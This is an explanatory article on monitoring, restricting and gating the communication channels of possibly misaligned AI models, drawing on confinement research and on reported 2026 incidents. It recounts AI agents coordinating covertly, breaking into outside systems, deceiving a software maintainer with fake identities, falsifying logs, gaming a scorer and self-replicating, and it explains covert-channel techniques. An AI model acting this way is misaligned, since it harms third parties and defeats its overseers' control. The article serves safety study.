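# Monitoring and restricting the communication channels of AI models that may be misaligned

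## The channels through which an AI model affects the world

Monitoring and restricting an AI model's communication channels is an approach to AI safety for cases in which nobody can verify that a capable model's aims match its developers'. It leaves those aims unchanged and monitors or limits what the model can send, to whom and in what form. Some proposals cut the model off from every network. Others allow it to answer only yes or no, or require that everything it sends be readable by people or checkable by machines. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain the interest in this approach by noting that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and that recent incidents show the systems sometimes do not.

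### Models, weights and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Before the model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a whole number. The model outputs more of these numbers, which the software turns back into text.

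A neural network turns input into output through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. The weights are the stored numbers that determine the results of those operations. Training sets them automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the model's output scores better on examples or tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. They change with every token, whereas the weights ordinarily stay the same from one question to the next. Engineers can print out both, but the numbers are unlabeled, which is why people often describe such models as black boxes.

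A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model together with software, which Willison calls a harness, that turns some of the text into actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. To get the weather in San Francisco, for example, the model writes the names of the weather tool and the city in that format. The harness detects this request, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The most powerful tools let the model run any code it writes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

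### What "misaligned" means

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and would not approve. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical study of the field's vocabulary, describes a "misaligned AI system" more loosely, as one that behaves in unintended ways. It also lists "goals", "beliefs" and "scheming" among the terms that have both a technical and an everyday sense.

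A model has an aim, in the sense used here, if its behaviour tends towards a particular result in varied circumstances, so that knowing the result helps to predict what the model will do next. A chess program, for example, has the aim of winning. The definition does not require the model to be malicious or conscious.

Suppose developers wanted a coding model to write working programs, and training rewarded it whenever a program passed its tests. The model may instead have learned to make tests pass by whatever means is easiest, including deleting a test that fails. That would be misalignment, even without ill will. A model that tries to repair the program but misreads a line has made an ordinary mistake. An observer may not be able to tell from a single incident which of the two has happened. One advantage of limiting a model's channels is that the limits apply in either case.

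### A coding agent and its channels

The engineering idea of a channel comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which describes a source that produces a message, a transmitter that turns it into a signal, a receiver that turns the signal back into the message, and a destination for which the message is meant. The channel is the medium that carries the signal from transmitter to receiver, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light. AI safety needs a broader definition, in which a channel is any path by which what a model computes can affect something outside that computation, including people, programs, other models and the model's own later runs. A channel can be described by naming its sender, its receiver and the form of what passes between them.

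Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find and fix a bug that sometimes makes a company's online shop charge customers a cent too much. The agent reads the shop's code, works out that a total is rounded twice, changes a file, runs the tests, downloads a newer version of a software library, asks a second agent to review the change, and reports back. The model is the sender in every row of the table below.

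| Channel | Receiver | Form | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the user | The engineer | Text | A report that the rounding error is fixed |
| Tool calls and network requests | The company's computers and outside servers | Commands that the harness carries out | Changing a file, running tests, downloading the library |
| Messages to other agents | The reviewing agent | Text | A request to check the change, with reasons for it |
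| Notes kept in memory | The same agent in a later session | Text in a file | A reminder of where the shop calculates its totals |
| Chain of thought | The model's own next steps, and anyone who reads the log | Text | Working out which of two functions rounds the total |
| Text later used for training | Models that do not yet exist | Text, which training turns into changes in weights | The saved record of the whole session |

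The agent's reply can change the shop, just as an edit to the code can, because the engineer acts on it. If the agent writes that all tests pass, the engineer may rely on that statement and release the new version.

Tool calls are also only text until the harness carries them out. The harness is ordinary software, so its developers can decide which commands it accepts. Network requests need particular attention because they can send information out even when their purpose is to bring it in. To download a library, for example, the agent has to send a request, and the outside server receives whatever that request contains.

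When agents work together by exchanging messages, a person reviewing their work has to piece together the reasoning behind a decision from several records, even when every message is in plain English. For example, a coding agent may have a good record of why it changed a file, and a reviewing agent a good record of why it approved the change, but neither record alone explains the decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a state distributed over many agents. Planning and deliberation take place across several contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds the full chain of reasoning.

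Notes in memory exist because a language model, as Willison describes it, starts each call from a blank slate. The harness keeps a conversation going by resending all of it with every call. A note in a file carries information into later sessions, so the agent that fixes the rounding error in March can influence the agent that works on the same code in June. At present such notes are usually text that an engineer can read. According to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), future systems might instead store memories as lists of numbers or keep updating their weights between sessions, either of which would be much harder to inspect.

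The chain of thought is the text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. It counts as a channel because the model produces each new token based on the text so far, so what it has already written affects what it does next. An operator can also read this text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sees this as a chance to stop treating advanced AI as a black box, but says this visibility is fragile.

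In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. Developers typically reward the final answer and let the chain of thought develop in whatever way helps to reach it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to activations in this respect. As a result, the chain of thought may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave, which is part of the reason it is of interest. However, it may not accurately describe the model's computation.

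Training text is the slowest channel and the easiest to overlook. If the company or the model's developer saves the session and later trains a new model on it, the agent's words help set the new model's weights. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that training on model-generated data can increase how much a model can control its own chain of thought.

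The table leaves out covert channels and activations. A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody built it for that purpose, such as the time an agent takes to respond. Activations stay inside the computation unless someone builds a tool to read them or a system that passes them on. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists internal activations among the places where an overseer can look, along with chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents. That list covers what a person can observe, whereas a list of channels has to cover everything the model can influence, whether or not anyone observes it.

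### Measuring what a channel can carry

Some proposals limit how much information leaves a model, which requires a unit for measuring information. Shannon started from the idea that the actual message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". The more messages the sender could have chosen, the more the receiver learns from finding out which one it was. If there are N equally likely messages, the choice carries log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N.

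If the engineer asks whether the bug is in the payment code, the agent can answer yes or no, so the answer carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the engineer asks which of 1,024 files contains the bug, and the agent names one file, the answer carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The engineer could have got the same information from ten yes-or-no answers, each ruling out half of the remaining files.

Capacity is the most information that a channel can carry, per message or per second. Shannon's example was the teletype, a machine for sending typed text by wire. It had 32 symbols, so each symbol could carry 5 bits, and a machine that sent n symbols per second had a capacity of 5n bits per second. Shannon pointed out that a real source might send less than this. For example, an agent that answers yes to every question sends no information, even through a channel with a capacity of 1 bit per answer.

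Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. This has two awkward consequences for AI safety. First, a small number of bits can do great damage. If an agent is asked whether a new version is safe to release, a single "yes" can send faulty code to every customer. Second, capacity depends on the messages the agent could have sent, and these may differ in ways the reader ignores. If the agent can report success in 1,024 different wordings, its choice of wording can carry 10 bits to someone who knows what to look for, even though the engineer reads them all as "fixed".

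### Monitoring, restricting and gating

The company can do three things about the agent's channels, and writers on AI safety do not always distinguish between them.

A monitor, which may be a person or a program, reads what passes through a channel and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, but several of the properties this depends on are weakening. Companies also combine monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with five successive stages: probes that look for warning signs in a model's activations, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a response by people.

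Monitoring alone does not stop an agent's actions. If the coding agent sends customer data to an outside server, a monitor that reads the log an hour later can tell the company what happened, but the data has already left. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) make the same distinction in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. They ask whether a developer would notice an agent that subverted its monitor, and explicitly exclude sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent can run) and measures that block its actions.

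Restricting a channel means narrowing or closing it. The company could run the coding agent on a machine with no internet connection, or let it download libraries from a single approved server. It could also accept only a file name in reply to the question about the bug. A restriction works whether or not anybody is watching, and it does not depend on recognising bad behaviour. But it also prevents any good use the agent would have made of what was restricted.

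During one of AISI's tests of cyber capabilities, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given them that access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Before it resumed most of its evaluations, it tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring the tests in real time, and reconsidered their design.

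Gating means making every message pass through one checkpoint, called a gate, that can block, delay, rewrite or check it. In the example, the agent might be able to change the live shop only by submitting a proposed change, which goes in after the tests have run and a person has approved it. The channel can still carry a great deal, but nothing takes effect until the gate lets it through. Gates often contain monitors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe using monitors to block an agent's actions before they cause harm. In that arrangement, the monitor reads the actions and the gate acts on the result.

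A gate has to come before the effect it is meant to control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, observes that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, asking is notification rather than control. How strict the gate must be therefore depends on what the company can undo. A check after the fact may be enough for a file edit, because engineers can restore an earlier version in seconds, but an email needs a check before it is sent, because no one can recall it once a customer has read it. A gate also covers only the paths that lead through it, so careful review of every code change does not stop an agent from contacting outside servers directly.

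These measures leave the model's objectives unchanged. Alignment research tries to produce models with the intended objectives, mostly by changing how developers train them and so changing the weights. A company that buys a coding agent usually has no part in this work, but it can still cut off the agent's internet access. The two approaches can overlap. If a developer trains a model on its monitor's alarms, the developer is no longer only monitoring it, because the alarms now alter the weights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that even monitoring may pressure agents to communicate in ways their overseers cannot read, if the overseers' constraints conflict with the agents' objectives.

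## The threats that restricting communication is meant to stop

The harm a misaligned model could do through a channel depends largely on who or what receives its messages. The coding agent can mislead an engineer with an ordinary sentence, but to affect a server it has to send commands that the server accepts. Sorting threats by receiver also helps in choosing a defence, because receivers need very different amounts of information.

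| Receiver | What the model would have to send | Roughly how much | Gate that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Text that persuades or deceives | One word to a few thousand words | Short answers in a fixed form; approval by someone other than the reader |
| Outside computer systems | Commands and requests | Often a few lines | A list of permitted destinations; approval before any action with outside effects |
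| A machine that could hold a copy of the weights | The complete weights | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes | A cap on outgoing data |
| Other AI systems | Requests, plans and results | Often one line per message | Separate storage for each agent; a single reviewed path for messages |
| Later runs and successor models | Notes, files or training text | A sentence or more | Erasing storage between runs; checking notes and training text before reuse |

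A hundred gigabytes of model weights is about a billion times the size of a line of text, which takes up about a hundred bytes. A cap on outgoing data that keeps the weights from leaving may therefore do nothing to stop a harmful command.

### People

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest controlled study of AI persuasion. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among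 people who initially disagreed.

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions they made about 22 such claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A single 200-word message was also persuasive, with roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

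In a follow-up experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set models against several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers coached the debaters and capped a model at roughly human length and speed, the model lost its lead but was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

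The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for elections, but less so for a company, because a model would have to persuade an engineer only once to get a release approved.

Getting someone to act may also work differently from changing their mind. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total. Conversation with a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy strategy that had worked so well at changing opinions was the least effective of eight at producing signatures. A limit that works by reducing the number of facts a model presents may therefore do less to stop it from getting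 an operator to act than to stop it from changing the operator's mind.

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade paid participants who were not guarding anything. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case in which nobody had asked for deception. During the July 2026 cyber tests in which agents had open access to the internet, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

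AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but it does not know to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional. Requiring the maintainer's approval worked as a safeguard. AISI adds that in several cases the agents were only narrowly stopped, and that this depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

### Outside computer systems

The strongest evidence about the threat to outside systems comes from an attack that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they could all use an internal service for installing software.

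Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had turned the shared service into a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

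The agents had reached the internet through the same service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked, and the attack did not improve their scores. They were misaligned in the same way as a coding model that deletes a failing test, but they broke into another company's computers. Anthropic reported similar break-ins during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

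OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculated afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, a security alert about unusual credential use started the investigation on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has since strengthened isolation and further limited internet access, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests models this capable with tools.

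### A copy of the weights

A model that copies its weights to a machine outside its developer's control escapes all of the developer's checks on its communication at once. This threat also requires sending far more data than any other. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, for example, has 122 billion weights, which take up about 122 gigabytes at one byte each.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into a server, copy a complete model to it and start the copy running. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Over a similar period, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33%. None of these models had access to its own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B.

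Several Qwen models copied their own weights, the most successful in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, that model took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread in a chain from one machine to three others across three continents. Each copy received the original instructions and continued without human help.

The instructions told the agent to do this, so the experiment measured its ability rather than its inclination. Each server also had a deliberate weakness and no other defences, while Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) points out that real networks often have security monitoring and tools that block attacks. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from a public website without copying anything from the machine it was on. A cap on outgoing data protects only weights that the developer has kept private.

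### Other AI systems

Agents need very little communication capacity to coordinate. The message board in the Hugging Face incident began with one agent asking for help, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. The agents divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, partly because some agents were willing to fail their own tasks to get information for the group.

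Agents also took instructions from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because that was outside its task. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A signal to proceed or not carries only one bit of information, so any practical limit on how much agents could send would have let it through.

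METR counted 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and left, and others objected to particular tactics.

The obvious way to control communication between agents is to give each one its own storage and send all their messages through one monitored channel. OpenAI lets some agents work together through an approved tool. It believes the unauthorised communication began because its models generalised from training in which they were supposed to collaborate. Agents given an approved channel may therefore still use others.

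### Later runs and successor models

Notes for later use can turn into messages between agents. OpenAI found that the unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note or file in an outside system, usually as memory. Other agents noticed it and realised they could use the same place.

In AISI's tests, one agent left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that had started the message board gave its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised much of the cheating.

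Deleting the messages that agents leave for each other is a partial remedy. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which also wiped a message board that agents had used during training. By 8 July, agents in the new tests had found a way to create another, because they could still write where other agents could read.

All these cases involve further runs of existing models. The evidence about successor models comes mainly from experiments on training data. In work on "subliminal learning", for example, one model acquires another's traits from text that appears unrelated to them, so checking the text for suspicious instructions would not catch the transfer.

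### The argument for gating

The case for dealing with all these threats by putting gates on channels rests on four premises:

1. A misaligned model can do harm only through a channel.
2. Developers can find every channel.
3. They can keep what passes through each channel too small to do harm, or make it understandable.
4. Whoever reads it can recognise danger in time to stop it.

If all four are true, developers can prevent the harm without knowing the model's aims. The claim that harm must pass through a channel is close to true by definition. But if "channel" is defined broadly enough to guarantee this, it is harder for developers to be sure they have found every channel.

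The assumption that developers can find every channel is hardest to defend when the threat involves outside computer systems. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents exploited a service that was there for an ordinary purpose. Preventing the weights from being copied depends on the same assumption, although copying is otherwise the easiest threat to block. A cap on outgoing data can stop a very large transfer without anyone understanding its contents, but only if it counts the data leaving by every path.

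Coordination between AI systems mainly casts doubt on the assumption that messages can be made small or understandable. A message can be as short as "GO" and still depend on what came before for its meaning. METR's investigators found entries on the message board hard to interpret without a lot of context. Messages to successor models cast further doubt on the assumption if training text can pass on traits that no reader can see in it.

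Dangerous persuasion is hard to recognise because the person reading it is also its target. In the experiment with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were false with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

When there are many agents, every receiver struggles to recognise danger in time. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reading agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless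 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which at least lets them act before they understand what happened.

### Whether containment can hold

Some writers think containment is underrated. They argue that even imperfect containment is useful, because each channel developers close removes some of the model's options and allows more time for other safety work. It also gives engineers specific tasks, such as disconnecting a machine or keeping the people who talk to the model apart from those who can release it.

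*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022), an essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, develops this view for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities or better. It treats every channel through which researchers learn about the model as a chance for the model to manipulate them. The essay therefore proposes weighing the scientific value of each bit of information against its risk. Researchers would begin with automated tests that return only a percentage, and would open wider channels only if the model passed. The essay concludes that, for a sufficiently capable model, adding another researcher or another tool for inspecting the model may do more harm than good.

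The opposing view is that containment would fail when it matters most, against a system far more capable than the people containing it. Such a system would find a channel they had missed or persuade one of them to let it out, and it would need to succeed only once. The essay partly agrees. It argues that containment is most likely to fail because the AI manipulates the researchers, and it expects overconfident managers or competition between developers to force a release eventually. But it also argues that some designs could be secure against even the most intelligent AI, such as a system that can only answer multiple-choice questions, with many experts checking the answers at length.

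The incidents of 2026 are inconclusive. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that the company had tested, and these models were far less capable than the superhuman systems that the sceptics have in mind. However, the sandbox contained a service with a live internet connection, so the incident provides little evidence about machines with no connection at all. The agents in AISI's tests did not try to break out of their sandbox, but they already had internet access and so had less reason to.

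How well a design holds up against a more capable model depends on which of the four premises it relies on. Such a model is better at finding overlooked channels and at misleading whoever reads its messages, but it still can't send more than one bit over a wire that carries only one. Containing a much more capable system would therefore have to depend more on physical isolation and very narrow channels, and less on the judgement of its readers, though they would still have to decide what to do with each answer.

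## Confinement and the problem of finding every channel

The argument for gating holds only if developers can find every channel out of a system, which computer scientists have doubted for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to whoever called it. He proposed rules that would prevent leaks through any identified channel, but he doubted that anyone could identify them all.

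### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson considers a customer who runs a program belonging to someone else. Suppose a shop uses another firm's payroll program to produce payslips from its staff's salaries. The operating system can stop the program from opening the shop's other files, but the program needs the salaries, and its owner may have written it to leak them. Wrong payslips would be evidence of a miscalculation, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

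Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel. Storage channels are anything the program can write and an outside program can read, at once or later. The payroll program might save the salaries in a file in its owner's directory, or keep them in memory until its owner next runs it. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill, which has to reach the owner. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, the program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and another program on the same computer can detect the changes in speed. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can transmit a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

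The bill is a useful example because nobody can abolish it. If the payroll firm may charge any whole number of cents from $10.00 to $20.23, there are 1,024 possible bills, so each can carry up to 10 bits, enough to tell the owner which of 1,024 salary bands the shop's director is in. The shop would see only a slightly odd price. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to between a few bits and tens of bits, but that cutting it to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

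Storage channels can be just as hard to notice. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A payroll program that is only allowed to read files can exploit this by opening a file to signal 1 and leaving it closed to signal 0. The owner's program reads each bit by trying to open the same file. With two more files for "bit ready" and "bit received", the two programs can exchange a message of any length.

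### Lampson's rules

The rules all depend on the program keeping no memory from one call to the next. Under total isolation, the program also may not call any other program. This is enough to confine it, but Lampson considered it quite impractical, because the ban extends to the operating system, which the payroll program needs even to read a file.

Transitivity relaxes the ban on calling other programs by letting the program call another that is either trusted or confined in the same way. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its developers have to make sure it offers no paths for leaks.

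Masking deals with the legitimate and covert channels by requiring the caller to determine everything the program puts into them. The shop could work out the bill in advance from a published price list, and the payroll firm could accept or refuse the job at that price. The bill then carries no information that the shop did not put there. Lampson compared this to the purchase orders that companies already used.

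Under enforcement, the operating system makes the program follow the caller's specification for covert channels. If the shop specifies that the job takes one minute with steady use of the disk, the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk accesses until an observer sees that pattern. This may take a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead, which takes fewer.

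Masking and enforcement work only on channels that somebody has identified. Lampson believed that an operating system had a surprisingly large but finite number of channels, and that its developers had to list and block them all. Yet he also thought that, except for very simple systems, nobody was likely to find a rigorous method of listing all the channels, and for the sake of argument he treated the examples he had thought of as a sufficient list.

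Later methods have made the search more systematic. In *The Confinement Problem*, Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) review forty years of this work and describe Richard Kemmerer's Shared Resource Matrix technique. The analyst makes a table of every resource that programs share and every basic operation the system offers. A resource that one program can change and another can observe is a possible channel. Crowell and colleagues note that this gives better assurance than ad hoc searching but no guarantee. An analyst who overlooks a shared resource will also miss the channels that run through it.

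### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US government accepted limited leakage in an official standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It set out classes of security for computers that handled secret material. It appeared in August 1983, and the Department of Defense adopted it as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. For the higher classes, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate how fast each could carry data.

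The Orange Book called a covert channel "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It accepted channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because removing them could be expensive and slow the system for everyone. It also advised that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. These figures were guidelines based on weighing cost against risk, not on how much leaked information would do harm.

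That amount varies enormously. At 1 bit per second, a program would need about 31,000 years to send out the 122 gigabytes of weights in a model like Qwen3.5-122B. A 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes, and a one-bit signal to start an attack would take one second.

### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a way to define security without listing channels. Their condition, noninterference, requires that nothing one user does affects what another user sees.

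Suppose Alice works with secrets and Bob must not learn them. Let w be any sequence of commands that the two might give the system, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with all of Alice's commands deleted. Let out(w) be what Bob sees after the system has carried out w from its starting state. Alice does not interfere with Bob if, for every possible w,

out(w) = out(purge(w))

Suppose that Alice and Bob share an empty disk with room for ten files, and that Bob can ask how many places are free. If Alice saves a file before Bob asks, the answer is nine, but if her command is deleted, the answer is ten. The answers differ, so the system fails the test, and Alice can send Bob one bit per question by saving or deleting a file beforehand. If the designers instead give each user five places and tell Bob only about his own, deleting Alice's commands never changes his answer. The condition then holds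 for every sequence of commands, including those nobody thought to try.

This is a great advantage over a list, since engineers can prove that a mathematical description of the system meets the condition. However, the proof covers only what the description includes. If "what Bob sees" leaves out how long he waits, Alice can still signal to him by keeping the disk busy. Crowell and colleagues describe an operating system called HiStar, whose controls on the flow of information remove obvious storage channels but whose model leaves out timing channels. To close timing channels, a system would have to give each program a clock that depends only on that program's own activity. That is hard when programs share a machine, and users can still look at a real clock. Designers therefore have to list everything an observer could notice, instead of every channel.

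### What changes when the program is an AI model

Like the payroll program, the coding agent from the earlier example handles a company's private data and runs on shared machines, and its developers can apply Lampson's rules to it. Erasing its notes between sessions makes it memoryless in his sense. Transitivity explains why the shared software service mattered so much in the Hugging Face incident. The agents could call that service, so their isolation depended on how secure it was.

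Lampson was protecting the customer's data from the program's owner, who would get it through the program. With a misaligned model, however, the customer distrusts the program itself, which may have no outside accomplice and no secret to leak. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that advanced agents can pose a substantial threat even in an environment that contains no sensitive information.

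Lampson also didn't need to worry about the payslips as a channel, because they went to the customer, who already knew the salaries. He mentioned that a program might not perform as advertised, but set this aside as a problem with no general technical solution short of certifying the program. For an AI model, this is the main problem, because even a misleading report to the engineer is a permitted output that goes to the right person. Masking can't help, because an engineer who could determine the answer in advance would not need to ask. Developers can restrict the answer to a few fixed options, which is the idea behind an oracle, but the model still chooses among them.

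Noninterference has the same difficulty. A company could require that its agent have no effect on what outside servers receive, but not that it have no effect on what the engineer sees, since such an agent would be useless. Goguen and Meseguer also allowed policies under which one user may affect another only through specified commands. A gate needs this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee would establish only that nothing bypasses the gate, and the messages that pass through could still do harm.

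An AI agent that can write and run code can also look for channels while it works, whereas the author of a leaky payroll program had to plan the leak beforehand. The agent explores the system as somebody actually set it up, which may differ from the design. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a covert channel may take some sophistication to exploit and considerable processing for each bit.

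### Tests that were thought to be sealed

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. It found three incidents in which the models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and later found a fourth. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company.

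The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The models could reach the internet during the exercises because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew this, and Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that the exercises were cut off from the internet. The instructions put no limits on where to look for the flag.

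| Model | What was open | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A route out through other machines | Took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's data | It used up its budget of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A direct internet connection | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's; took user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
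| Claude Mythos 5 | Internet access through credentials it found in the exercise | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A route out through the machines it was told to attack | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

These models used ordinary internet connections that a simple check could have found, not covert channels like the signals in disk speed that worried Lampson. The research model's route out was a failure of transitivity, because the model was supposed to be confined but could call machines that were not.

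The same error affected other developers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September Irregular had said the same of a case at Google. Irregular's chief executive later said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day, according to *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg).

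The open paths were also hard to find afterwards. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-ins, much as Lampson would have predicted. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one behind the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

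### What Anthropic concluded about the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable that they had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It changed its view in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the behaviour as misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

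The change rests partly on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of them probably indicated a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this more often but acted much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

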